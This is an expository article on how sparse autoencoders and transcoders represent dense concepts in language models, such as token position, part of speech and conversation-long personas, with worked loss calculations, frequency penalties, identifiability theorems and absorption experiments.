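# How sparse interpretability methods handle dense and ubiquitous concepts

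## Sparse dictionaries and what makes a concept dense

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by studying the intermediate values it computes. One of its standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few parts. Ideally, each part stands for something a person can name, such as Korean text or an academic citation. The method assumes that only a few of these parts matter at any one point in a text. This is true of many concepts, but language models also represent some variables that matter almost everywhere, such as a word's distance from the start of the text. It is not obvious how a method designed for rare concepts will handle these variables.

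### Activations, directions and superposition

A transformer, the common type of language model, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes one vector per token, called the token's activation, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. The vector at layer 10 is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all modules up to layer 10. Information from an early layer can persist to the end, which suits variables that later layers need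 all the time.

Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons, the individual units of an MLP, with mixed success. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Directions in the space of activations work better than single neurons. In this linear picture, each feature, meaning a variable the model itself represents, has its own direction d, and its strength a on a given token is the distance the activation extends along d. The whole activation is then the weighted sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ⋯ over all features. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation and cite a fair number of counterexamples.

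A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, others whose directions are not quite perpendicular to it appear slightly active too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varied how often the features were active. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing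 in opposite directions along the same line. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so interference does less harm.

The assumption of sparsity comes largely from Elhage and colleagues' toy-network experiment, which also suggests that the assumption may not hold for every feature. A feature that is always active constantly interferes with its neighbours, and in the toy network such a feature either got its own dimension or was not represented. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

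Bricken and colleagues had two further reasons to look for a sparse description. First, the features people had already found in language models looked highly sparse, which fits an old hypothesis that many hidden variables in nature are sparse. Second, recovering 4,096 feature strengths from 512 numbers is impossible in general, because infinitely many combinations fit, but it can become possible if nearly all the strengths are zero. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues point out that, even without it, neurons with mixed meanings can arise and dictionary methods can find interpretable directions.

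### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are bias vectors, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Column i of D is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and the columns together form the dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, reserves the word "latent" for these learned entries to distinguish them from the model's own features, which they may not match.

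Training adjusts the matrices and biases, over millions or billions of activations, to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, the right-hand term adds up the strengths of the latents, and the constant λ sets their relative weight. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that raising λ makes the code sparser and easier to read but loses information. Designers usually fix every column of D at length one. Otherwise training could shrink z and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. The average number of active latents per token is called L0. Dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,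 trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

The penalty above, known as L1, pulls every active latent towards zero, even those that should be strong. Later designs avoid this. TopK, from Gao and colleagues, keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens as long as it averages k. JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in *Gemma Scope 2*, learn a separate threshold for each latent and set the latent to zero below it. They penalize the number of active latents instead of their summed strength.

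None of these rules ties a token's code to the codes of neighbouring tokens. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the assumption behind the BatchTopK objective, which is that the codes of different tokens are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption is a poor fit for a variable that stays the same for a whole conversation.

An SAE reconstructs its own input. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it reads an MLP's input and reconstructs the MLP's output, so its latents describe a step of computation rather than a state. The skip transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2* add a linear map from input to output alongside the sparse code, to handle the part of the MLP that behaves linearly. In a cross-layer transcoder, latents read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use these models to trace how a language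 model arrives at a particular prediction. All of them use a sparse code for reconstruction, so the question of how to represent dense variables applies to each.

### Linear probes and principal components

Two older tools keep turning up in the evidence on dense variables, because neither assumes sparsity.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on labelled activations to read out one concept. To answer "is this token a noun?", the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and converts it into a probability. Because it needs labels, it finds only concepts the researcher thought to look for, and its success shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. However, a probe does not penalise a concept for being common. Gao and colleagues applied the same idea to single latents, searching for the one that best predicted the label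 in each of 61 labelled tasks. If a probe on the full activation does well and the best single latent does badly, the dictionary has not captured the concept well in any one latent, though the comparison does not show what happened to the concept instead.

Principal components are computed from the variance of the data, without labels. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most around their mean, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Reconstructing activations from their mean and the first r components gives the smallest squared error that any r fixed directions can achieve. Nearly every token has a non-zero coefficient on every component, so this code is about as dense as a linear code can be.

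### Dense concepts, dense directions, dense latents

Papers on SAEs use "dense" to describe concepts, directions inside the model, and latents. These uses are easy to mix up, which causes a good deal of confusion.

A concept is dense if it has an informative value on a large share of tokens. Density is a property of text, so one can establish it without examining a model. Every token has a position and a part of speech, so both concepts are dense. But a dense concept may divide into categories that are each much rarer. Most tokens are not nouns, for example, and a sparse code could easily represent part of speech with one latent for nouns and another for verbs.

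A direction is dense if the model's activations have a non-zero coefficient along it on most tokens. Interference gives almost any direction a tiny coefficient on almost any token, so the definition needs a cutoff below which a coefficient counts as zero. A dense concept need not have a dense direction, because a model could ignore the concept or spread it over several sparse directions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B for signals that track position. They measured how far the activation extends along a latent's direction rather than whether the latent was active, because the direction might carry position even on tokens where the value falls below the latent's threshold.

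A latent is dense if it is active on a large share of tokens, and Sun and colleagues use a threshold of 10%. Density is a property of the dictionary and depends heavily on its settings. The average density is L0, the average number of latents active per token, divided by the total number of latents. With 32 active latents out of 32,768, that is 0.1%. With 512 out of 2,048, one of the settings that Gao and colleagues tried, it is 25%, so many latents have to be dense whatever the model represents.

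Designers can also suppress dense latents. McDougall and colleagues penalized frequently active latents, and an aggressive version of the penalty left none active more than 10% of the time. The underlying model, Gemma 3, presumably still tracks position, so the absence of dense latents from a dictionary is poor evidence that the model has no dense directions. Their presence is better evidence that the model has such directions, at least in Gemma 2, where Sun and colleagues traced dense latents to a specific part of the residual stream.

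Latent activations cannot be negative, so a variable that can be positive or negative needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, and each may be active on only half of all tokens or fewer. Sun and colleagues found that most latents with a density above 30% come in such antipodal pairs. Gao and colleagues may have seen one of these pairs in GPT-2 small, where the two densest latents both track position and are active on about 40% and 35% of tokens.

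### Density, variance and dimension

A dense feature may account for little of the variance in the activations. Suppose a feature has strength a on a fraction p of tokens and strength zero on the rest. The variance it produces along its direction is a²p(1 − p). This variance grows with the square of the strength, but the factor p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25 and falls to zero as p approaches 1. A feature of strength 1 on half of all tokens produces a variance of 0.25, while a feature of strength 100 on one token in 128 produces about 78.

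Real models contain signals of that second kind. Massive activations are enormous values that appear at a few token positions, often the very first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, and traced this to massive activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token cut the share from 97% to 3%, and the latents that jointly rebuild the component are active almost nowhere else. The direction with by far the most variance is thus close to silent on ordinary text. (Qwen-2.5-7B behaves differently: the share stayed at 99.7% without the first token.)

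SAEs trained from different random starting points reconstruct this one component from different latents. In one GPT-2 dictionary, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no counterpart in another run. Someone who saw only that instability could easily attribute it to density, when a few huge values had caused it.

At the other extreme, a variable with the same nonzero value on every token has a density of 1 and a variance of zero. Principal component analysis removes it when subtracting the mean, so none of the components represent it.

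The number of dimensions a feature needs is separate from how often it is active. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a feature as a subspace of one or more dimensions instead of a single direction. A model that placed the days of the week around a circle would need two dimensions for them, but would use those dimensions only on the few tokens where a day of the week matters. Distance from the start of the text could need just one dimension and be in use on every token. A part of the activations could also be both dense and multidimensional. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues hypothesize that activations contain such a component and that it is inherently unsuited to sparse coding.

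### Density depends on the text

A concept's density is the share of tokens on which it is present, so it depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a chatbot talks like a pirate for 3,000 tokens at a user's request. Within the conversation, the persona is present on every token. In a corpus where one document in 100,000 contains anything similar, and documents are of roughly equal length, its density is at most 0.001%. An SAE trained on that corpus might well give the persona an ordinary sparse latent, but if the SAE were trained only on this conversation, the persona would be constant across its training data.

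Most published densities come from measurements on pretraining text or text like it. For the SAEs they trained themselves, Sun and colleagues measured density on 100 million tokens of C4, a corpus of web pages. McDougall and colleagues used 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. For the chat versions of the models, they trained the SAEs further on users' prompts and Gemma's replies. A variable such as "this is the assistant speaking" is presumably rare in pretraining text and nearly universal in those replies. Excerpt length also matters. Gao and colleagues trained on 64-token excerpts, in which position has only 64 possible values and no state can last longer than a paragraph.

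Position, part of speech and a conversation-long state such as a persona make good test cases because they are dense in different ways. Position is a quantity that has a value in any text, and it always helps prediction somewhat, since a full stop becomes more likely the longer a sentence runs. Part of speech also has a value nearly everywhere, but it is categorical and changes from word to word. A persona hardly changes while it lasts, and whether it counts as dense depends entirely on which text is sampled. Several states that matter for safety, such as a model's recognition that it is taking a test, could be of this last type.

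### What can happen to a dense variable

If a model represents a dense variable along some direction, training an SAE on its activations can have six outcomes for that variable, and several can occur at once.

- The dictionary keeps the variable, as a dense latent or an antipodal pair.
- The variable splits. Several narrower latents cover it between them, and no single latent corresponds to the whole. Nouns might come out as place names, units of measurement and a long list of others.
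- More specific latents absorb it. A general latent exists but stays silent wherever a specific one already carries its direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words beginning with S that fails to fire on "short", because a latent for that particular word fires instead.
- The variable merges with others. If two features always occur together, then according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. When their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, a single latent along the combined direction does the work of two. In a related failure, hedging, one latent mixes features that are merely correlated, because the dictionary has too few latents to go round.
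- The variable moves into the bias.
- The variable stays in the reconstruction error.

A variable that ends up in the bias or in the error leaves no latent to inspect, so these two outcomes are the easiest to overlook. The bias b is part of every reconstruction. If a feature has the same strength a on every token, adding a times its direction to b reconstructs it perfectly without using a latent. Sometimes the constant part is removed before the activations reach the SAE, as when Delisle and Tan subtract the mean activation. An SAE trained only on conversations with one persona would lose the persona in this way. If a variable is on for 95% of tokens, the bias can carry its usual value while a latent marks the exceptions.

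The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild, and a good overall score does not show what it contains. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations, but almost all of that variance lies along the first principal component. The SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, which is enough to include a dense variable of modest size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of reconstruction error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, cites a finding that SAEs rebuild earlier tokens more easily than later ones, but sets the effect of position aside in its own analysis. The finding hints that the error may contain information about position, but later tokens could also be harder to rebuild because their activations contain more information overall. Showing that position itself is missing from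 a dictionary would require training one probe for it on x̂ and another on x − x̂, then comparing the two.

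## What the training objective does to a frequently active variable

For a simple variable, one can calculate which code minimizes an SAE's training loss. The best code depends on whether the variable is binary, numerical or categorical, and on how strongly the model represents it. High frequency often does not put a variable at a disadvantage, but it does change where in the dictionary the variable ends up.

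### The L0 penalty is a sum of firing frequencies

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained JumpReLU SAEs to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents, so λ is the price of one latent firing on one token. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out what this implies for frequent latents. If latent i fires on a share pᵢ of tokens and the dictionary has M latents, the average penalty per token is

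λ(p₁ + p₂ + ⋯ + p_M)

The sparsity penalty depends only on the total activity of the latents, so one latent that fires on 90% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as 900 latents that fire on 0.1% each. The penalty therefore does not specifically discourage dense latents, and one can persist as long as it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty.

TopK SAEs behave similarly, because they fix the sum of the latents' firing frequencies at k. With k = 32, a latent that fires on 90% of tokens accounts for just under 3% of that sum. When it fires, it displaces another latent, and the reconstruction error that latent would have removed remains.

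The older L1 penalty increases with a latent's strength. A latent firing at strength 10 adds ten times as much L1 penalty as one firing at strength 1, while both add the same L0 penalty. L0 should therefore penalize strong dense latents relatively lightly. Consistent with this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, in dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents above 10% frequency than Gated SAEs, an earlier design with an L1 penalty. A Gated SAE with shared encoder weights is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, so the loss is a more likely cause than the architecture.

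In each dictionary, fewer than 0.06% of latents, or at most about 80, were this frequent. Eighty such latents would still account for at least eight of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token.

### Coding the exceptions to a yes/no variable

As an illustration, suppose a model represents a yes/no variable along a direction d. The strength is a on the share p of tokens where the variable is true, and zero elsewhere. Nothing else interferes with d, and the bias can take any value. An SAE could handle the variable in three ways:

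- With no latent, the best the bias can do is add the average strength, pa, on every token. The remaining error averages p(1 − p)a².
- A "present" latent adds a along d whenever the variable is true. This leaves no error and costs λp.
- An "absent" latent works the other way round. The bias adds a along d on every token, and a latent with direction −d cancels it where the variable is false. This also leaves no error, and costs λ(1 − p).

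With a = 2 and λ = 0.5, the loss per token is:

| Share of tokens where true | No latent | "Present" latent | "Absent" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

When a variable is active on 90% of inputs, a latent that fires when the variable is present gives a higher loss than no latent. The code with the lowest loss represents the variable's usual presence in the bias and uses a latent for the inputs where it is absent. If the variable is active on every input, there are no such exceptions, so the code uses only the bias.

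If 90% of a corpus is in English, the code with the lowest sparsity penalty represents English in the bias and has a latent only for other languages. Even that latent may be unnecessary if the dictionary already has latents for French, German and so on, since each of them can also cancel the English part of the bias. The SAE then reconstructs "this is English" perfectly, but anyone searching its latents for one that fires on English text will find none.

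The same calculation shows which variables the SAE should drop. Giving a variable its own latent lowers the training loss if a² is greater than λ divided by the larger of p and 1 − p. This threshold is highest, at 2λ, for a variable that is true half the time, and falls to about λ for one that is very rare or nearly universal. With λ = 0.5, a weak variable of strength 0.8 should get a latent if it is true on fewer than 22% or more than 78% of tokens, but not in between.

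Frequent variables also have an advantage when a dictionary has too few latents to represent every variable. In the table, the best latent lowers the loss by 0.31 for a variable active 90% of the time and by about 0.035 for one active 1% of the time, so the first few latents should go to common variables. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result on synthetic data, where SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only the most frequent features.

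### Whether training finds the cheapest code

The table gives the best possible codes, which training may not reach. Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L0 penalty only to the thresholds above which latents fire, so the rest of the SAE learns from the reconstruction error alone.

Suppose a "present" latent has already formed for the variable that is true on 90% of tokens. It reconstructs the variable perfectly, so changing its direction or the bias would not reduce the reconstruction error. Raising its threshold until it stopped firing would reduce the penalty by 0.45, but until the bias adjusted, it would add an error of 4 on 90% of tokens, or 3.6 on average. The latent should therefore stay, even though an "absent" latent would incur a ninth of the penalty.

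The starting value of the bias could then decide the outcome. A common recipe from Gao and colleagues starts it at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. If only the yes/no variable varied, the bias would start at the variable's usual value. Real activations vary in many other directions too, which should pull the starting point towards the mean. McDougall and colleagues start the bias at zero, which is closer to the "present" code.

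### Quantities and opposite latents

Position is a quantity, so the calculation is slightly different. Let v be the difference between the variable's value and the value stored in the bias. Using a latent on a token removes an error of v² and adds a penalty of λ, so the latent should fire only when |v| exceeds √λ, which is about 0.71 for λ = 0.5.

Suppose the variable follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Without a latent, the error is 1. A single latent can only move the reconstruction in one direction from the bias, so it works best when the bias is well below the average. It then fires on 61% of tokens, for a total loss of 0.42. Two latents with opposite directions lower the total loss to 0.32. The bias stays at the average, one latent handles values above 0.71, and the other handles values below −0.71. Each fires on 24% of tokens.

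As λ falls, the gap where neither latent is active closes, and each latent's firing rate approaches 50%. One of the two is then active on almost every token, so the variable constantly takes up one slot in the budget. Sun and colleagues describe these as antipodal pairs, and the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* adds that the two latents in a pair never fire together.

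How much a pair of latents improves on a single latent depends on how the variable's values are distributed. If the values are spread evenly over a range, one latent with a well-placed bias does exactly as well as two. Token positions are spread evenly in excerpts of a fixed length, although the model's internal measure of position may not be. The loss alone therefore does not guarantee that position will produce a pair.

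### Categories and splitting

Part of speech has many values, and the word itself usually determines which one applies. Suppose a dictionary already has a latent for each common word, and all nouns share a "noun" direction in the model. A general noun latent would add one firing to every noun. If nouns make up 20% of tokens and λ is 0.5, this adds an average of 0.1 per token to the sparsity penalty. If each noun's latent instead includes the noun direction, the latent for "river" adds both "river" and "noun" without an extra firing. A word like "run" can have one latent as a noun and another as a verb, with only one firing at a time.

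An L1 penalty also favors combining parts into one latent. For two perpendicular parts, each of strength 2, the penalty is 4λ if they have separate latents and 2.83λ if one latent represents both.

Splitting requires more latents, but the loss does not penalize dictionary size. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a dictionary of 131,000 latents could hold two for each token. Rare nouns without latents of their own still need a general noun latent, so that latent should remain but fire mainly on them. This is called absorption, and the LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* predicts that it will break up part-of-speech latents in standard SAEs.

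Position is harder to split in this way because it does not depend on the word. To build position into the word latents, a dictionary would need a separate copy of "river" for each range of positions. A persona can also accompany any word, so building it in would require the same duplication. If this argument is right, part of speech should split, but position and personas should not.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a more general version of the argument. If two yes/no features, A and B, sometimes occur together, a dictionary with one latent for each has an average of p(A) + p(B) active latents. With three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both", the average falls by p(A and B) and the reconstruction is the same. Splitting therefore lowers L0 whenever the features overlap. In the extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible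 activation would have an L0 of 1 but explain nothing.

They propose to minimize description length instead, meaning the number of bits needed to transmit the code. A yes/no latent that fires on a share p of tokens takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. If A and B are independent and each is true half the time, splitting lowers L0 from 1 to 0.75 but raises the description length from 2 bits to 2.43. When the two features are strongly correlated, splitting saves bits as well.

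Description length also treats density differently from L0. The entropy H(p) is the same for p and 1 − p, so if 90% of tokens are English, a latent for "English" and a latent for "not English" each take 0.47 bits per token. Under L0, the "English" latent adds nine times as much to the penalty as the "not English" latent.

### Penalizing frequency directly

Smith and colleagues wanted to get rid of latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, many of which seemed uninterpretable. They added a term to the penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. In the notation used here, the new penalty has the form

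λ[p₁(1 + p₁/s) + p₂(1 + p₂/s) + ⋯]

where s is the frequency at which the added term becomes as large as the original one. Latents far below s cost almost the same as before, while those above it quickly become expensive. A simpler penalty on the squares alone would undercharge very rare latents. For a given average frequency it would minimize the variance, and so remove rare latents as well as dense ones.

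The team trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents from scratch at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning data. The new penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents and did not noticeably change the rest of the frequency distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the L0 penalty at the same sparsity, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had worried in 2024 that removing dense latents might push the performance of JumpReLU SAEs back towards that of Gated ones, but this did not happen in this experiment.

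Smith and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. They argue that the usual average over latents is misleading, because a dictionary could score very well even if a few uninterpretable latents reconstructed the whole activation, as long as all the others responded to specific word pairs. They therefore also weighted each latent's score by how often it fires.

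The unweighted scores showed no clear pattern. On the weighted scores, the new penalty tended to beat the standard JumpReLU loss, though Gated SAEs scored best when few latents were active. Frequent latents were generally less interpretable than rare ones at every sparsity level, but even the dictionaries trained with the new penalty had some interpretable frequent latents. The weighted scores of these dictionaries improved as L0 increased beyond a certain point, and the team could not explain why.

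The team was not sure that the new penalty was an improvement. Some dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody has learned to interpret. The penalty might also just split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret, which would effectively hide the problem without solving it. They thought Gated SAEs might do this too.

The yes/no example shows why this doubt is reasonable. Take a variable that is true on half of all tokens, again with a = 2 and λ = 0.5, and set s to 0.1. Using one latent now incurs a penalty of 1.5, which exceeds the error of 1.0 from having no latent. Five latents that each cover a fifth of the cases incur a total penalty of 0.5, and fifty that split the cases evenly incur 0.275. The plain L0 penalty is 0.25 for all three codes. The new penalty thus creates an incentive to split the variable, or to leave it in the reconstruction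 error if there is no convenient way to split it. In both cases, a frequency histogram would look equally free of dense latents.

DeepMind nevertheless adopted the idea for its Gemma 3 dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues used a variant of this penalty on frequent latents, adding it to a main penalty that keeps the number of active latents near a target. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every model in the release had the variant.

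### Is a frequency penalty ad hoc?

A reader of Smith and colleagues' post objected that the penalty had no principled basis. The reader argued that frequent latents might be the axes of a dense subspace or of a multidimensional feature, in which case splitting them would move the dictionary further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores rose. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, and noted that the ordinary sparsity loss is at least connected to description length.

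Smith and colleagues had already raised much of this, and agreed that something pathological was plausible. One of them replied that ad hoc training methods have often worked surprisingly well in machine learning, as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader agreed in principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores do measure this.

Description length supports the objection more strongly than the reader suggested. Leaving aside the bits needed for a latent's strength, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens takes about 11 bits per firing to encode, because its firings are hard to predict. A latent that fires on 90% of tokens takes about half a bit per firing. By this standard, each firing of a dense latent should be penalized less than each firing of a rare one. The L0 penalty is the same for both, and the quadratic penalty is larger for the dense one.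 This does not show that the quadratic penalty is bad for interpretability, however, because a short code is not necessarily a readable one.

Controlling the frequency of individual latents has precedents. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) describes an older type of sparse autoencoder that penalizes each hidden unit if its average activation departs from a target. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) adjust each latent's bias during training to control how often it fires. They prove that a version of this method recovers every feature under certain conditions, including that each activation combines only a few features with non-negative strengths. This gives frequency control some theoretical support, but because the proof assumes sparse data, it offers little guidance on how to handle a variable that is always on.

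### When the dictionary is unique

An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which the data determine the dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves one for SAEs with at most k active latents per token. If two such SAEs reconstruct the activations well and meet the theorem's other conditions, they have nearly the same latents, apart from their order and sign, and nearly the same codes.

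Two of the other conditions matter for dense variables. First, the latents active on either of two randomly chosen tokens must point in directions nearly perpendicular to one another. Second, active latents must occur in varied enough combinations that, for any two latents, there is some chance of drawing one token that uses the first and another that uses the second, with no active latents in common.

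A latent that fires on every token violates the second condition, because any two tokens have it in common. A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Let u be the direction of the variable that is always on, with strength s, and let v be the direction of some other feature, with strength t. For any number c,

su + tv = (s − ct)u + t(v + cu)

Both sides use two latents and give the same activation, so the reconstruction error and L0 are identical as long as s − ct stays positive. The loss therefore does not determine whether the second latent represents v alone or v mixed with some amount of u.

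Tokens that contain v without u help separate the two features, because on those tokens the mixed latent would wrongly add some u. If u is present on 90% of tokens and v independently on 1%, one token in a thousand contains v without u. The theorem requires only that this probability is above zero, so it still applies when u is present on 90% of tokens, but few tokens then provide the evidence that separates the two features.

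A signed quantity also violates the first condition if two opposite latents represent it, since d and −d are as far from perpendicular as two directions can be. Nelson and colleagues avoid such pairs by letting latents take negative values. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, this raised the overlap between the active latents of two training runs from 0.40 to 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but made reconstruction slightly worse. If the resulting single latent fires on every token, however, it violates the second condition instead. The theorem does not apply to the variable in either case, though an SAE may still recover it. Their synthetic tests do not show whether it can, because each of the 4,096 concepts was active on only about 1% of samples.

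Other theorems use different notions of sparsity. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, require that at most k features are active at once and that any 2k of the feature directions are linearly independent. If the directions are known, these conditions make the code unique. In 768 dimensions, k can be at most 384. The sparsity condition limits how many features are active together but not how often each one is active, so a variable that is always on takes up one of the k places.

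Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove full recovery only in the limit where features are so rare that two almost never occur together. Outside that limit, features can shrink or disappear from the code. In one of their examples, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, so they partly cancel and the SAE recovers strengths of 0.2 and 0. If the first feature were always present at strength 1.0, the SAE would miss the second wherever it was weaker than that. However, their SAE has no bias, and in the setting of the first calculation a bias could absorb a constant feature and let the SAE recover the weaker one.

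## Experiments with known features: splitting, absorption and merging

Calculating the best code for a variable does not show what a trained SAE will do with it, and nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check an SAE against. Researchers therefore build artificial activations from features they define themselves. They choose a set of directions, decide how often each is active, and add up the active ones to make each training example. After training an SAE on these examples, they can compare every latent with the feature it should represent. Several of these experiments test dense features directly by including features that are active on 25% or even 40% of examples.

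### Absorption in a four-feature model

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature had strength 1 whenever it was active. Feature 0 was active on 25% of examples and the other three on 5% each. When the features were active independently of one another, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four perfectly, including the dense feature 0.

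The team then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also active, just as the word "short" occurs only where "starts with S" is true. Feature 1 still occurred on 5% of examples. Latent 0 still pointed along feature 0, but it now fired only when feature 0 occurred without feature 1, so it was active on about 20% of examples instead of 25%. Latent 1 fired whenever feature 1 was active, and its direction was the sum of the two features. Features 2 and 3 were unaffected. Latent 0 was still dense, and someone who looked only at the examples where it fired would see feature 0 every time, with no sign that the latent missed a fifth of feature 0's occurrences.

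The paper proves that this lowers the loss. Let f₀ and f₁ be the two directions, and let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Latent 0 responds to f₀ − δf₁, and latent 1 adds f₁ + δf₀. When both features are active, latent 0 has strength 1 − δ and latent 1 has strength 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₀ + (f₁ + δf₀) = f₀ + f₁

which is perfect for every δ. The summed strength of the two latents averages

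0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ)

and falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The proof lets latent 1's direction grow longer than one. If training fixes its length, full absorption gives 0.27, which is still an improvement. The saving is proportional to how often the specific feature occurs, and each specific feature offers its own, so a general feature can lose cases to many latents at once.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied slightly, a single combined latent could no longer match both features' strengths, so latent 0 fired alongside it as a correction. Latent 0 fired at about 0.22 instead of its full strength of 1, and stopped firing when feature 0 weakened to 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases. For a dense variable whose strength carries information, partial absorption could be more misleading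 than a latent that doesn't fire, because the latent stays active but no longer tracks the variable's value.

The same pattern can occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues saw it in a BatchTopK SAE trained on twelve features, where the general feature was active on 40% of examples.

### First letters in Gemma 2

Spelling is a convenient test in a real model. Every alphabetical token has a first letter, so the concept is dense, though each of its 26 values is much rarer. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and found the latent most similar to that probe in each of several hundred SAEs, mostly from Gemma Scope, Google's earlier release for Gemma 2.

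No SAE matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision (the share of a detector's positives that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). In the sparsest SAEs, the letter latents were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. In the least sparse SAEs, they found more words but also fired on incorrect words.

The failure on "short" occurred at layer 3, where the main latent for words beginning with S had an F1 of 0.81. A latent for the word "short" fired in its place. This latent's cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S, but had no significant effect if the S component was removed from the latent first. The model was therefore using first-letter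 information that had moved to the "short" latent.

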